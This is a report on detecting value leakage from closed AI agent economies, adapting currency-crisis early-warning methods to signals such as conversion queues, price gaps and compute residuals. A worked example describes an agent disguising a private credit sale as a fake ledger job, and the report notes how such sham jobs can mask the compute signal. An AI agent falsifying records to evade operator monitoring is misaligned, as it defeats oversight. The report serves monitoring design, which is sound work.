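# Leading indicators of leakage from closed AI agent economies

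## What leakage from a closed agent economy is

A closed agent economy is a group of linked markets in which AI agents trade with each other behind a boundary that limits exchange with the human economy. The agents are programs, mostly built on language models, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They pay each other in an internal currency, called credits here. Leakage occurs when value created or held inside crosses the boundary by a route that the operator has not approved or does not record. Because thousands of agents trade at machine speed, an operator who wants to detect leakage early will mostly have to rely on aggregate signals, such as totals, prices and rates across the whole economy.

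### Why the boundary has to let something through

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of a closed agent economy, which it calls a "sandbox economy". In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One assistant gives way in return for a payment in agent currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its own user.

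Tomašev and colleagues describe these economies by their origin (designed or accidental) and their permeability, which is how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other. Permeability ranges from a completely sealed economy to one with no real boundary, where agents take part in the human economy.

The argument for a boundary is that it limits contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which researchers commonly attribute to automated trading, a market collapsed faster than people could react. A similar collapse among agents could do a great deal of harm outside a permeable economy, but little outside a well-insulated one. However, the same paper states that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which use ordinary money. If nothing the agents produce can reach anyone outside, nobody has a reason to run them,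 except perhaps as an experiment.

A few months later, several of the same researchers named this conflict "the leakage problem" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the market is worth having because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a way out. They worried mainly about dangerous capabilities getting out, which is a broader concern than the escape of value. Their proposed solution also applies to leaks of value. It is a permeable sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every channel.

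It is less clear how much of this an operator can enforce. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call permeability both a controllable design variable and a collective property that no single actor controls. Both can be true if control requires many parties to maintain the boundary together, even though each might gain by not cooperating. They had in mind an agent economy spread across many firms. The operator of a single platform has more control because it keeps the ledger and can expel members, but it still cannot stop an outsider from offering dollars for credits.

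Online games faced this problem long ago. Blizzard Entertainment, the publisher of *World of Warcraft*, forbids players to trade the game's gold for real money and can ban those who do. The European Central Bank nevertheless reported in *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) that there seemed to be a black market in the gold. In *Virtual Currencies* (2014), FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a currency as convertible as long as some people offer to exchange it and others accept, whatever its issuer's rules. A robust black market can therefore make an officially closed currency convertible in practice.

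### Credits, the conversion gate and what counts as leakage

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a currency made for agents because it helps insulate the agents' trading from the rest of the economy. They expect that holders may want to exchange it for ordinary money, a budget of computing time, or a budget to act in the real world, and that people may have to oversee those exchanges. They also discuss community currencies, the local money that some towns and associations issue. The strictest design for these allows no exchange, and a looser one keeps it under a fairly low limit.

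The conversion gate is the official channel for such exchange, usually with a limit. Roblox, an online game platform, runs one for the people who build its games. Under its rules as of June 2026, a creator can turn "Earned Robux" into dollars at a standard rate of $0.0038 each. The minimum is 30,000 Robux ($114), and a creator can complete at most one cash-out per calendar month. Staff review every request, and the first review takes around ten business days. Robux that a user bought or received as a transfer do not qualify. Roblox can reject a request from anyone who has tried to exchange Robux for money by another route.

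That last rule separates approved exchange from leakage, regardless of size. Any number of credits can pass through the gate under its rules without being leakage, but a private sale of just 500 credits is leakage. The size of a flow does matter for how much an operator should care about it.

Theft and overcharging are also separate from leakage. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud against agents that spend money, includes a case in which a genuine seller delivers a real service but charges 30% above the listed price. The seller has taken money improperly, but if buyer and seller are both inside the boundary and the money stays there, no value has leaked.

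Value can leave a closed agent economy without any credits changing hands. The ECB distinguishes two links between a virtual currency and the real economy: a monetary flow, through currency exchange, and a real flow, through the purchase of real goods and services. A closed agent economy has both, because an agent's owner can sell the credits or sell the agent's work directly to an outside customer for dollars. An operator that monitors only the credits will miss these direct sales.

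### How value gets out

From here on, this report uses an invented example of an economy with 10,000 agents that records 100 million credits of trade a week. At the official rate of $0.01 per credit, that trade is worth $1 million. The gate converts at most 1 million credits a week, or $10,000, which is 1% of recorded trade. Shared evenly, that gives each agent 100 credits a week, or $1.

Suppose an agent has built up 50,000 credits, worth $500 at the official rate. With an even share of the gate, its owner would need 500 weeks, almost ten years, to cash out. This gives the owner a reason to look for another route. The owner, or the agent acting on the owner's instructions, searches for one, perhaps by asking trading partners whether any of them pay in dollars. They find an outside firm that wants credits to hire agents inside, and agree on a price of $0.007 per credit. The agent transfers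 its 50,000 credits to the firm's agent, and the ledger records a payment for a data-cleaning job that nobody did. The firm then sends $350 to the owner's bank account, outside the closed economy. After a few deals like this, the owner may move the agent's work permanently to an open venue, meaning a market or payment network outside the boundary that any agent can join.

In this example, the credits changed holders but none left the ledger, so an operator who checks that the total still adds up will find nothing wrong.

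The other kind of leak follows the same steps but involves a different transfer. The agent does a job for an outside customer on the platform's computers, and the customer pays $350 directly. The ledger has no entry for the job, although the platform's computers ran it. Some leaks skip steps. For example, an owner who had already found an outside customer before joining doesn't need to search for one.

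Each of five candidate signals covers part of this sequence. Conversion demand is the amount of credits that agents or their owners ask to exchange at the gate, whether or not those requests are filled. A price gap is the difference between the inside and outside prices of the credit itself or of a good such as an hour of compute. An off-platform payment reference is a mention, in messages or task text, of a way to pay or be paid outside the recorded system. The compute residual is metered compute minus the compute that recorded tasks should have used, and energy use can serve as a rougher measure. The fifth signal is the movement of agents to open venues.

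| Step | Signal that observes it | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to leave | Conversion demand, price gap | Requests to convert 3 million credits in a week when the limit is 1 million; credits on offer outside at $0.007 |
| Search for a route | Off-platform payment references | Messages asking who pays in dollars |
| Agreement with a counterparty | Off-platform payment references | Messages with an amount and a wallet address |
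| Transfer | Compute residual | Machines busier than the recorded tasks explain |
| Settlement outside | None directly, unless the money moves on a public ledger | Usually nothing |
| Lasting departure | Movement to open venues | Agents that go quiet inside and turn up active elsewhere |

Two of these placements are less clear-cut than they look in the table. An hour of compute has an outside price whether or not anyone is leaking, so a gap between its inside and outside prices can be purely a motive to leak. The credit has an outside price only once someone outside quotes one, and by then buyers and sellers have at least begun to find each other.

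Two kinds of leakage move the compute residual in opposite directions. Work sold to an outside customer raises it, because the machines ran but no task in the ledger accounts for the compute. A sham job that disguises a sale of credits lowers it, because the ledger contains a task that used no compute. If both kinds of leakage grow together, they can partly cancel in the total.

### Pressure, leakage and timing

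The first row of the table describes pressure to leak, not leakage itself. If owners ask to convert 3 million credits in a week and the gate converts 1 million, requests for the other 2 million wait in a queue. If the owners all wait, leakage is zero. The queue might have an ordinary cause, such as many owners paying a bill in the same week. An operator who treated the queue as a leak would be punishing people for using the approved channel.

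Leakage can also occur without visible pressure, which is probably worse for the operator. An owner who never meant to use the gate adds nothing to conversion demand. The gate's rules also hide some demand. A Roblox creator with 20,000 Earned Robux has too few to meet the minimum for filing a request, so a count of requests understates demand by an amount that depends on that minimum.

The terms "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" come from the study of recessions. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up the first modern list of business cycle indicators in the 1930s, and The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts indicators by when they move. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration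 of unemployment, turn after it. In this report, a leading signal moves before leakage, a coincident signal moves with it, and a lagging signal moves after it.

The Conference Board warns against dismissing lagging series, which can reveal imbalances building up in an economy. Lagging signals could also confirm that an earlier alarm about a leak was right, and an operator needs that confirmation to learn which alarms to trust.

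The analogy is limited, though. In The Conference Board's scheme, the coincident series (employment, production, income and sales) define the business cycle, so economists can date a recession and say that new orders fell some months before it. Leakage has no such series, because much of it consists of what the operator does not record. Before calling any signal "leading", researchers have to establish when the leak began, either by investigating confirmed cases or by building a simulated economy in which they can see both sides of the boundary. They need that date to score a signal, including its lead time (how long before the leak it first gave warning).

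### What nobody has tested yet

A search up to early December 2026 found related work but no published test of these five signals on an agent economy.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a real, small and bounded market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for them. The company then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. *Project Swap* tested how well agents trade for people, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anyone taking part had little reason to smuggle value out, because only a book was at stake and the other traders were colleagues.

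*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace for 30 days, with seven-day continuations in which 20 agents are under test. It measures safety failures, completed transactions and simulated earnings. A test of leading indicators needs a leak with a known starting date. A simulation like this could in principle include one, but *BazaarBench*'s published measures do not cover leaks. *Agentic Commerce Bench* concerns detection at the level of the individual agent and its payments.

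*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of x402, an open protocol for payments by software agents, comes closest in method. Its main test for fake activity is whether value ever crosses the boundary of a cluster of wallets. If every transfer provably circulates within the cluster, the study classes the payments as fictitious. A perfectly sealed agent economy would fail this test, which fits the earlier point that such an economy would be useless. An operator would use the same kind of flow graph for the opposite purpose, treating crossings as the cause for concern. But the study covers an open network where transfers are public, whereas an operator can't see a bank payment between an agent's owner and an outside firm.

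Other researchers have asked for early-warning measures without testing any. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, lists early indicators of payment stress caused by agents as future work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues call for key risk indicators in agent markets but say that many of their proposed measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

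The case for each signal in the following sections is therefore inferred from related evidence on currency crises, online games, human marketplaces, recent incidents with AI agents, and agent payments on public ledgers. People made most of the decisions in the older evidence. They got tired, feared bans and took days to find a buyer, and agents may behave quite differently in all three respects.

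## How a warning signal is scored

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a method for scoring warning signals, known as the signals approach. In a currency crisis, holders of a country's money rush to exchange it, and either its price collapses or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. The method's main measure is still in use, for example in *Markov-switching and noise-to-signal ratio approach…* (Sugiyanto, Nirwana and colleagues, 2026). The operator of an agent economy could score conversion demand or any other candidate signal the same way if it had a list of dates on which leaks began.

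### Hits, misses and false alarms

An analyst first chooses an indicator, such as export growth over the past year, and a threshold beyond which it gives a warning. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set thresholds relative to each country's own history, so their export indicator gives a warning in the worst 10% of that country's months. The analyst then chooses a window, the period within which a crisis must follow for the warning to count as correct. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used a window of 24 months.

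They defined a crisis as a month in which a combined measure of the fall in the currency and the fall in reserves was more than three standard deviations above its average. Every month then belongs in one of four cells.

| | A crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Signal rings | Hit (A) | False alarm (B) |
| Signal stays silent | Miss (C) | Correct silence (D) |

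The noise-to-signal ratio comes from these four counts:

Noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

A warning signal's score is the share of calm months in which it goes off, divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which it does. A signal that scores 1 is useless because it is as likely to go off in a calm month as in a pre-crisis month. Lower scores are better, and a signal with some hits and no false alarms scores 0.

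Suppose the operator of the invented agent economy has 200 weeks of records containing five known leaks. With a four-week window, 20 of those weeks count as preceding a leak. The signal goes off in 12 of those 20 weeks (0.60) and in 18 of the other 180 (0.10). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. Of the 30 alarms, 12 (40%) were correct.

*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) reprints the original 1998 results, which cover 20 countries and 72 crises. These are the four best and three worst indicators by ratio.

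| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with at least one alarm beforehand | Alarms that a crisis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (how expensive the currency is compared with its trend) | 0.19 | 57% | 67% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 85% | 49% |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 64% | 49% |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 80% | 46% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 54% | 26% |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 49% | 25% |
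| Lending rates relative to deposit rates | 1.69 | 67% | 18% |

The real exchange rate still ranked first when other researchers repeated the analysis. Edison got a ratio of 0.22 for it on slightly different data. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, also got 0.22, using 25 countries and 87 crises, and the ranking of the other indicators barely changed.

However, the indicator with the best ratio gave no warning before 43% of the crises. Edison found the same pattern in a larger set of 28 countries, where the real exchange rate ranked first of 21 indicators by ratio but only 15th by the share of crises it signaled. The currency had been overvalued for a long time before some crises, and each of those months counted as a separate hit, but before many others it never crossed the threshold. The invented signal could have the same flaw. Its 12 hits might be all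 four weeks before three of the leaks, with none before the other two. An operator should therefore count how many leaks had any warning, as well as how many weeks were hits.

The share of crises caught is also misleading on its own, because even a useless indicator has many chances to give a warning in the 24 months before a crisis. The ratio of lending to deposit rates gave a warning before 67% of crises, even though its warnings were more frequent in calm months than in pre-crisis months.

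### Where to set the threshold

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart tried a range of thresholds for each indicator and kept the one with the lowest ratio. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises* (Bespalova, 2015) shows the drawback of this choice. Bespalova tested signals at fixed horizons, for instance checking whether a crisis came one month after the alarm instead of at any time in the next 24 months. These are the results for the real exchange rate, based on 76 crises between 1970 and 1995.

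| Threshold (percentile) | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73rd | 45 | 31 | 1,685 | 0.46 | 2.6% |
| 80th | 32 | 44 | 1,261 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 89th | 23 | 53 | 712 | 0.38 | 3.1% |

Moving from the 73rd to the 89th percentile removes more than half of the false alarms but also misses almost half of the crises caught at the 73rd. An analyst who looked only at the ratio would choose the 89th percentile and miss 53 of the 76 crises.

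Bespalova prefers the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. She proves that it is never stricter than the threshold with the lowest ratio of false-alarm rate to hit rate, so it catches at least as many crises. Which threshold is better depends on the user. A government that would suffer badly from an unexpected crisis can tolerate many false alarms, but an investor who sells at each one loses money.

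### What the base rate does

The base rate, meaning how often leaks occur at all, doesn't appear in the noise-to-signal ratio. It makes an enormous difference to how many alarms are right. If p is the share of weeks that precede a leak and N is the noise-to-signal ratio, then:

Share of alarms that are right = p ÷ [p + N × (1 − p)]

In the invented example, p is 10% and N is 0.17, which gives the 40% found by counting. If only 1% of weeks preceded a leak, 20 such weeks would be spread over 2,000 weeks of records. The signal would still ring in 12 of the 20, but also in 10% of the 1,980 calm weeks, which is 198 false alarms. Only 12 of the 210 alarms, or about 6%, would precede a leak.

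The signal is as good as before, but there are far more calm weeks in which it can give a false alarm. It would need a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.01 for half of its alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%. The best of the 1998 currency indicators had a ratio of 0.19.

The base rate depends partly on the window the analyst chooses. Reinhart and colleagues used a 24-month window and had a base rate of 27–29%, because a single crisis turns the two years before it into pre-crisis months. Bespalova used a fixed horizon and had a base rate of about 1.2% a month. Alarms from the real exchange rate were right 62% of the time in the first study and 3% of the time in the second (at the stricter threshold), but in both studies a crisis was between two and three times as likely as usual after an alarm. The share of correct alarms therefore means little without the window and the base rate.

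When leaks are rare, silence can be more informative than an alarm. In the 1% version of the example, a leak follows only 8 of the 1,790 silent weeks, or about 0.4%. Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000) applied this idea in *Safety from Currency Crashes* by looking for conditions under which no crisis had ever followed within 12 months, such as reserves above some multiple of short-term debt. In 31 emerging markets between 1985 and 1998, they classified 47% of calm months as safe or nearly safe, with an estimated crisis risk below 1%. A similar method might help an operator with few investigators identify weeks that probably don't need them.

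### How early the warnings came

A signal can have an excellent ratio and still arrive too late, because a 24-month window counts an alarm in the final month the same as one two years ahead. Edison found that the real exchange rate crossed its threshold in nine of the 24 months before Mexico's crisis of December 1994. The reserves signal crossed only once, in December 1994 itself, so it was a coincident signal in that episode, while the exchange rate was a leading one.

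The same difference appears across many crises in Bespalova's tests at fixed horizons. The measure is the probability that an indicator looks worse in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen calm one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For reserves, it fell from 0.71 at one month ahead to 0.54 at 24 months. For the real exchange rate, it fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. Four of the eight indicators, including industrial production and domestic credit growth, failed this test, although earlier studies with the 24-month window had rated them useful.

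### The record on later crises

The economists calculated all of the 1998 ratios from the same crises they used to set the thresholds. With many possible indicators and only a few dozen crises, some indicators will fit the past by luck, so later crises are a fairer test.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well the models available in 1996 would have predicted the Asian crises of 1997. They fitted the signals approach to data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, and compared it with events up to December 1997. When they counted any probability above 50% as an alarm, the model caught 5 of 122 pre-crisis months and raised one false alarm. At a 25% cutoff, it caught 31 and raised 52 false alarms, 63% of all its alarms. They concluded that "most crises are missed and most alarms are false."

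The model still did better than guessing. At the 25% cutoff, a crisis followed 37% of alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. The other two models Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts. But Berg and Pattillo's counts imply a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.6 for the combined signal, compared with 0.25 for the best single indicator on the older data.

Economists dispute how much the novelty of the Asian crises explains. Some blamed weak banks and investor panic, which the models barely measured. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian ones were not a new variety, since they also struck economies already in distress. If novelty was the cause, the operator of an agent economy is at a disadvantage, having no earlier leaks of the same kind to learn from.

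Edison's results for the same period were also mixed. Six indicators were signaling a crisis in Thailand in May and June 1997, just before it devalued its currency in July. Few did so for Indonesia, which had one of the worst crises. Edison thought the method helps identify vulnerable countries for closer study but predicts timing poorly and raises many false alarms.

IMF staff then tracked several models as events unfolded, which removes the temptation to adjust a model after the fact. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) reported in *Assessing Early Warning Systems* that one long-horizon model beat both guesswork and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

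Bespalova's test on 23 crises between 1996 and 2003 produced the most discouraging results. With a threshold chosen on the earlier data, the real exchange rate signalled all 23 crises nine months ahead, but it also gave false alarms in 1,397 of the 1,597 calm months. The reserves signal, at its strict threshold, raised only 109 false alarms one month ahead but missed 20 of the 23 crises. A threshold that was reasonable in one period can be badly wrong in the next, and an agent economy may change more in a few months than a country does in years.

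Leading indicators have been better at showing which countries are vulnerable than at predicting when a crisis will come. *Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?* (2012) found that reserves in 2007 and recent real appreciation both helped to predict how hard the crisis of 2008–09 hit a country's currency. The real exchange rate had also been the best indicator in 1998. An operator with several linked markets might likewise learn which one is most likely to leak, even if it can't predict when.

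Even these tests can make a signal look better than it is if they use figures that nobody had at the time. Boonman and Jacobs (2017) predicted crises in eight Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries for 2010–2014. The warnings were worse when they used the early estimates a forecaster would have seen than when they used the latest revised data. Osband and Van Rijckeghem describe a subtler version of the problem. If an analyst calculates a trend from data that include the crash of 1997, Southeast Asian economies will seem to have been clearly overheating beforehand, because the crash pulled the trend down. An operator should therefore save each week's readings before refunds and late records change them.

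### What an operator has to fix before scoring anything

The operator needs to define a leak with a minimum size. Among 10,000 agents, at least one probably sells a few hundred credits privately every week. If each such sale counts as a leak, every week precedes a leak and there are no calm weeks for comparison. The operator might instead define a leak as beginning when more than 500,000 credits leave by unapproved routes within a week.

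A fixed amount is safer than a statistical rule such as "far above average". Edison used such a rule and identified five crises in Malaysia before April 1995. When the data were extended to 1999, all five disappeared because the 1997 crash was large enough to raise the threshold above them. *Comparing the Performance of Logit and Probit Early Warning Systems* (2014), which covers 29 emerging markets, also found that performance can depend heavily on how a crisis is defined. It recommends a definition that captures more crises, at the risk of more false alarms.

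Confirming leaks is harder than defining them, since an operator may never learn of one that no signal caught. Suppose the operator in the 200-week example investigates only when the signal goes off. The operator confirms the 12 hits but counts the 8 weeks in which the signal missed a coming leak as correct silences. The hit rate then appears to be 100% and the ratio 0.10 instead of 0.17, so investigating less makes the signal look better. To avoid this, investigators also have to audit some silent weeks, chosen at random. They could also pose as outside buyers of credits and see who sells.

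The evidence that confirms a leak must also be separate from the signal under test. Bespalova warns that results tend to look better when researchers use the same data to date crises and to predict them, and so took crisis dates from earlier publications. If an operator uses a high compute residual to confirm a leak, that residual is bound to score well. An alarm that leads the operator to stop a leak in time can also be wrongly recorded as false.

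The window should depend on how long the operator needs to respond and how fast agents can move. A two-year window suits finance ministries, but agents might go from searching for a buyer to settling a deal within an hour. A one-hour warning is useful if the response is automatic, but not if staff need three days to review it. A long window also delays learning. Berg and Pattillo pointed out that a forecaster in April 1997 could use data only up to April 1995, because nobody yet knew whether the later alarms were right. With a four-week window, the operator would wait only four weeks to find out whether an alarm was right.

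Finally, the operator has to estimate the cost of responding to alarms. If staff spend $200 reviewing each alarm, each correct alarm costs $500 when 40% of alarms are right and $3,500 when about 6% are. The invented economy's gate converts only $10,000 a week, so at the lower rate the reviews could easily cost more than the leaks. Closing the gate at every alarm would be worse, because each false alarm would block up to $10,000 of approved conversions and give honest owners a new reason to look for another way out.

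## The case for watching conversion demand and price gaps

A gate that converts too little should push owners to look for another way to cash out, just as a closed gate would. An owner who sells credits privately risks losing the account to a ban, or handing over the credits and never being paid. Selling through the gate carries neither risk, so most owners will probably try it first and look for a private buyer only if the gate is too slow or too expensive. If they do try the gate first, the operator will see unmet conversion requests before much value has leaked out.

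Online games give this argument some support. CCP, the company behind the space game *EVE Online*, spent years banning people who sold the game's currency, ISK, for real money. In April 2008, according to EVE News 24 (2014), a CCP employee conceded that "there will always be demand for ISK" and pointed players to prepaid game-time codes that they could trade for it. From February 2009, CCP sold a tradable item called PLEX on its website. A player can buy PLEX for dollars and sell it for ISK to another player, who can use it to pay for game time.

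In June 2005 Sony Online Entertainment, the publisher of *EverQuest II*, opened Station Exchange, an auction site where players could sell characters, items and coin for real money, and studied the results for 12 months (Sony Online Entertainment, 2007). Players traded $1.87 million in the first year, according to Ten Ton Hammer, although only 9,042 of the 40,663 players on the servers involved had registered. GamesIndustry.biz quoted the economist Edward Castronova, who thought that making the trade official had "little effect on whether people do it" but greatly reduced fraud. According to Koster's *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange*, disputes over item sales had taken up 40% of customer-service time, and total customer-service time fell after the site opened.

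If Castronova was right, players wanted to trade with or without an official route, and blocking official conversion will mostly send them elsewhere. But Sony was promoting its own auction site, and neither game shows whether demand for official conversion builds up before private sales begin, because in both the black market existed before the official exchange.

### The same pressure as a queue or as a price

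Pressure on a gate takes a different form when the rate is fixed than when it can move. The European Central Bank discovered this by accident through its weekly loans to banks. From January 1999 to June 2000 it announced a fixed interest rate, let banks bid for any amount, and filled the same proportion of every bid. The market rate was above the ECB's rate for most of the second half of that period, so its loans were a bargain.

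The ECB's *Bidding behaviour of counterparties in the Eurosystem's regular open market operations* (2001) reports that banks bid for €8,491 billion on 6 June 2000, more than 100 times what they needed. A week earlier the ECB had filled less than 1% of each bid. It then switched to auctions in which each bank named the rate it would pay, subject to a minimum. Banks adapted almost immediately, and the lowest successful rate tracked market rates closely. The gap between market rates and the ECB's own rate, which had driven the size of the bids, now mainly affected the rates that banks offered.

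The gate in the invented economy has a fixed rate of $0.01 and a limit of 1 million credits a week, much like the ECB's first system. Because the rate is fixed, pressure inside the boundary can appear only as unfilled requests, and only the outside price can move. An operator has reason to watch both, because the queue omits owners who have given up on it and sold elsewhere, and there is no outside price to watch until somebody quotes one.

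The operator could also use the ECB's solution and auction the right to convert 1 million credits each week to the owners willing to accept the lowest rate. If the auction cleared at $0.008, the operator would learn how eager owners were to leave, and it wouldn't have to find a black market first.

### An index of pressure

Economists have a standard way to combine the two forms, known as exchange market pressure. Lance Girton and Roper (1976), in *A Monetary Model of Exchange Market Pressure*, applied it to Canada. The total pressure on a currency is the fall in its price that the government allows plus the fall that it prevents by spending reserves:

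Pressure = percentage fall in the currency + fall in reserves as a percentage of the monetary base

The monetary base is the cash in circulation plus the money that banks hold at the central bank. The formula assumes that spending reserves worth 1% of the base always prevents a 1% fall in the currency. Patnaik, Felman and Shah (2017) point out in *An exchange market pressure measure for cross country analysis* that there is no reason for this to hold in every country.

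Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz offered a way around the problem in 1996. They divided each component by its own standard deviation, so that a component counts for more when it moves by an unusual amount, and added the rise in interest rates relative to a reference country:

Pressure = (fall in currency ÷ its standard deviation) + (fall in reserves ÷ its standard deviation) + (rise in relative interest rates ÷ its standard deviation)

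Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used a similar index to date their crises. The index becomes unreliable when a government fixes the exchange rate, because the rate's standard deviation is then close to zero and even tiny movements get a very large weight. Patnaik and colleagues found that the index showed little pressure on China's currency between 2003 and 2006, when China was accumulating reserves to stop the currency from rising.

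Their alternative expresses everything as a percentage change in the exchange rate:

Pressure = change in the exchange rate + (ρ × intervention)

Here ρ is the percentage change in the exchange rate that each $1 billion of intervention prevents. Patnaik and colleagues estimated it from 39 cases in which a country moved between a floating and a fixed rate. They divided the variability of the exchange rate while it floated by the variability of intervention while the rate was fixed, assuming the underlying pressure was equally variable in both periods. They estimated about 2% per billion for Brazil and about 106% for Kenya, whose currency market is far smaller.

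The index needs two changes before it can work for credits. The official rate never moves, so the price term has to come from the outside market. The reserve term is no better, because the gate pays out the same 1 million credits whether owners ask for 1.1 million or 3 million. Unfilled requests have to replace it. The interest rate has no counterpart unless the operator pays owners to hold credits. This leaves:

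Pressure = (rise in outside discount ÷ its standard deviation) + (rise in unfilled requests ÷ its standard deviation)

Suppose the outside discount normally changes by about 3 percentage points a week and unfilled requests by about 400,000 credits. If the discount rises from 14% to 20% in one week and unfilled requests rise from 1.2 million to 2 million credits, each term equals 2 and the index is 4.

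The version with ρ may suit an operator better, because an operator can measure ρ by experiment, which few central banks would dare to do. It could raise the gate's limit to 2 million credits in a few randomly chosen weeks and track the discount outside. If the extra million narrows the discount by 5 points, the first million probably narrows it by a similar amount. A 20% discount with the gate open would then correspond to about 25% with the gate shut.

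Neither version of the index gives lead time by itself. Economists mostly use it to date crises, not to predict them. Eichengreen and Naef (2020), for instance, built a daily index for the European currency crisis of 1992–93 to pinpoint when and where it was most severe. When a currency is under attack, the pressure the index measures is the crisis itself. In a closed agent economy, pressure can precede leakage only if owners wait a while for official conversion before they bypass it.

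### What the requests measure

The operator can track conversion demand through the week's total requests, its unfilled requests, and the share of earnings presented for conversion. Unfilled requests are those left after the gate has converted up to its limit. The share of earnings is total requests divided by everything the agents earned that week, which in the invented economy is the 100 million credits of recorded trade.

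| | Calm week | Pressured week |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 0.8 million | 3 million |
| Converted at the gate | 0.8 million | 1 million |
| Unfilled requests | 0 | 2 million |
| Share of requests filled | 100% | 33% |
| Share of earnings presented | 0.8% | 3% |

The last row corrects for growth in trade. If trade had also nearly quadrupled, the rise in requests would be weak evidence of how badly owners wanted to leave. CCP's economist watched a related ratio, PLEX's share of the value of all trade in *EVE Online*. It was about 25% in the last quarter of 2011, and The Nosy Gamer (2016), a blog about the game, reports that this had begun to worry him.

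Rationing can produce most of an increase in requests from 0.8 million to 3 million credits, so the increase need not mean that the wish to leave has nearly quadrupled. Suppose owners together want to convert 1 million credits, which the gate could fill in full. If they all expect to receive a third of what they request, they will all request three times what they want. Requests come to 3 million, the gate fills a third of each, and everyone gets the amount they wanted. The operator sees 2 million credits of unfilled requests, even though all the real demand has been met.

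A small shortage is enough to start this. Suppose owners want 1.1 million credits a week, unfilled requests lapse at the end of the week, and owners set each new request by dividing the amount they want by the share of their last request that was filled. Requests are 1.1 million in the first week, 1.21 million in the second and 1.33 million in the third. They pass 3 million in the twelfth week, although owners still want only 1.1 million.

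To correct for this kind of inflation, the operator can multiply this week's requests by the share that the gate filled last week. In the twelfth week, 3.14 million × 35% gives the true figure of 1.1 million. By the same calculation, a jump from 0.8 million to 3 million right after a week when the gate filled every request is not this kind of inflation, so the operator should take it more seriously. Owners might still have inflated their requests because they expected a shortage, though, and AI agents may be quicker than people to predict what others will request.

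Banks did behave roughly this way under the ECB's fixed rate. Ehrhart (2001), in *European Central Bank operations*, reproduced the system in a laboratory experiment and concluded that it can encourage banks to keep raising their bids. Stores do it too, but on a far smaller scale. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined a supplier with 73 stores over 1,370 days and found that stores rushed to build up private stocks when they expected a shortage. These runs added 6% to 19% to the study's measures of how much orders overreact to sales, far less than a hundredfold increase. A store that over-orders may have to pay for goods it cannot sell, whereas banks had to provide collateral only for the amount they received, so an oversized bid cost a bank nothing unless the ECB filled it.

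How well conversion requests reflect real demand will therefore depend on the gate's rules. If owners have to lock up the credits they ask to convert, nobody can ask for more than they hold. A "uniform" rationing rule, which fills every request up to a common cap, would also help. With a cap of 2,000 credits, an owner who wants 1,500 gets 1,500, and an owner who wants 5,000 gets 2,000 however much they request. Zaragoza Logistics Center, which tested the theory in laboratory experiments, explains that proportional rationing encourages retailers to inflate their orders, whereas under a uniform rule their best strategy should be to report what they really need. In an agent economy, however, an owner could split a balance among ten agents and convert up to ten times the cap.

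The number of people making requests may be more reliable than the amount they request. From spring 1999 until the end of the ECB's fixed rate, the number of bidding banks stayed fairly stable at around 788 while their bids grew enormously. No single correction would have worked for every bank, because some increased their bids much more than others. The three largest bidders of May 2000 had multiplied their bids by an average of 31 since June 1999, while the three largest of June 1999 had multiplied theirs by less than four.

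Expectations can also move requests in either direction. ECB (2000) attributes a record €4,166 billion of bids on 14 March 2000 to banks' belief that it would raise interest rates two days later. In April 1999, when banks expected a cut, they bid for only €67 billion, too little for their own needs. Similarly, owners will rush to convert if they hear that the operator may lower the conversion rate next month, and will wait if they hear that it may raise the rate. The operator could easily mistake the resulting empty queue for good news.

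### Two kinds of price gap

An outside price can refer to the credit itself or to something that credits buy, and the two gaps mean different things.

| Gap | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cheaper outside | $0.008 against the official $0.01, a 20% discount | Holders accept less in order to get out |
| Credit dearer outside | $0.012 against $0.01 | Outsiders want in and cannot buy enough credits officially |
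| Good cheaper inside | An hour of compute for 150 credits ($1.50) against $2.00 | Agents can profit by selling compute or finished work to outsiders |
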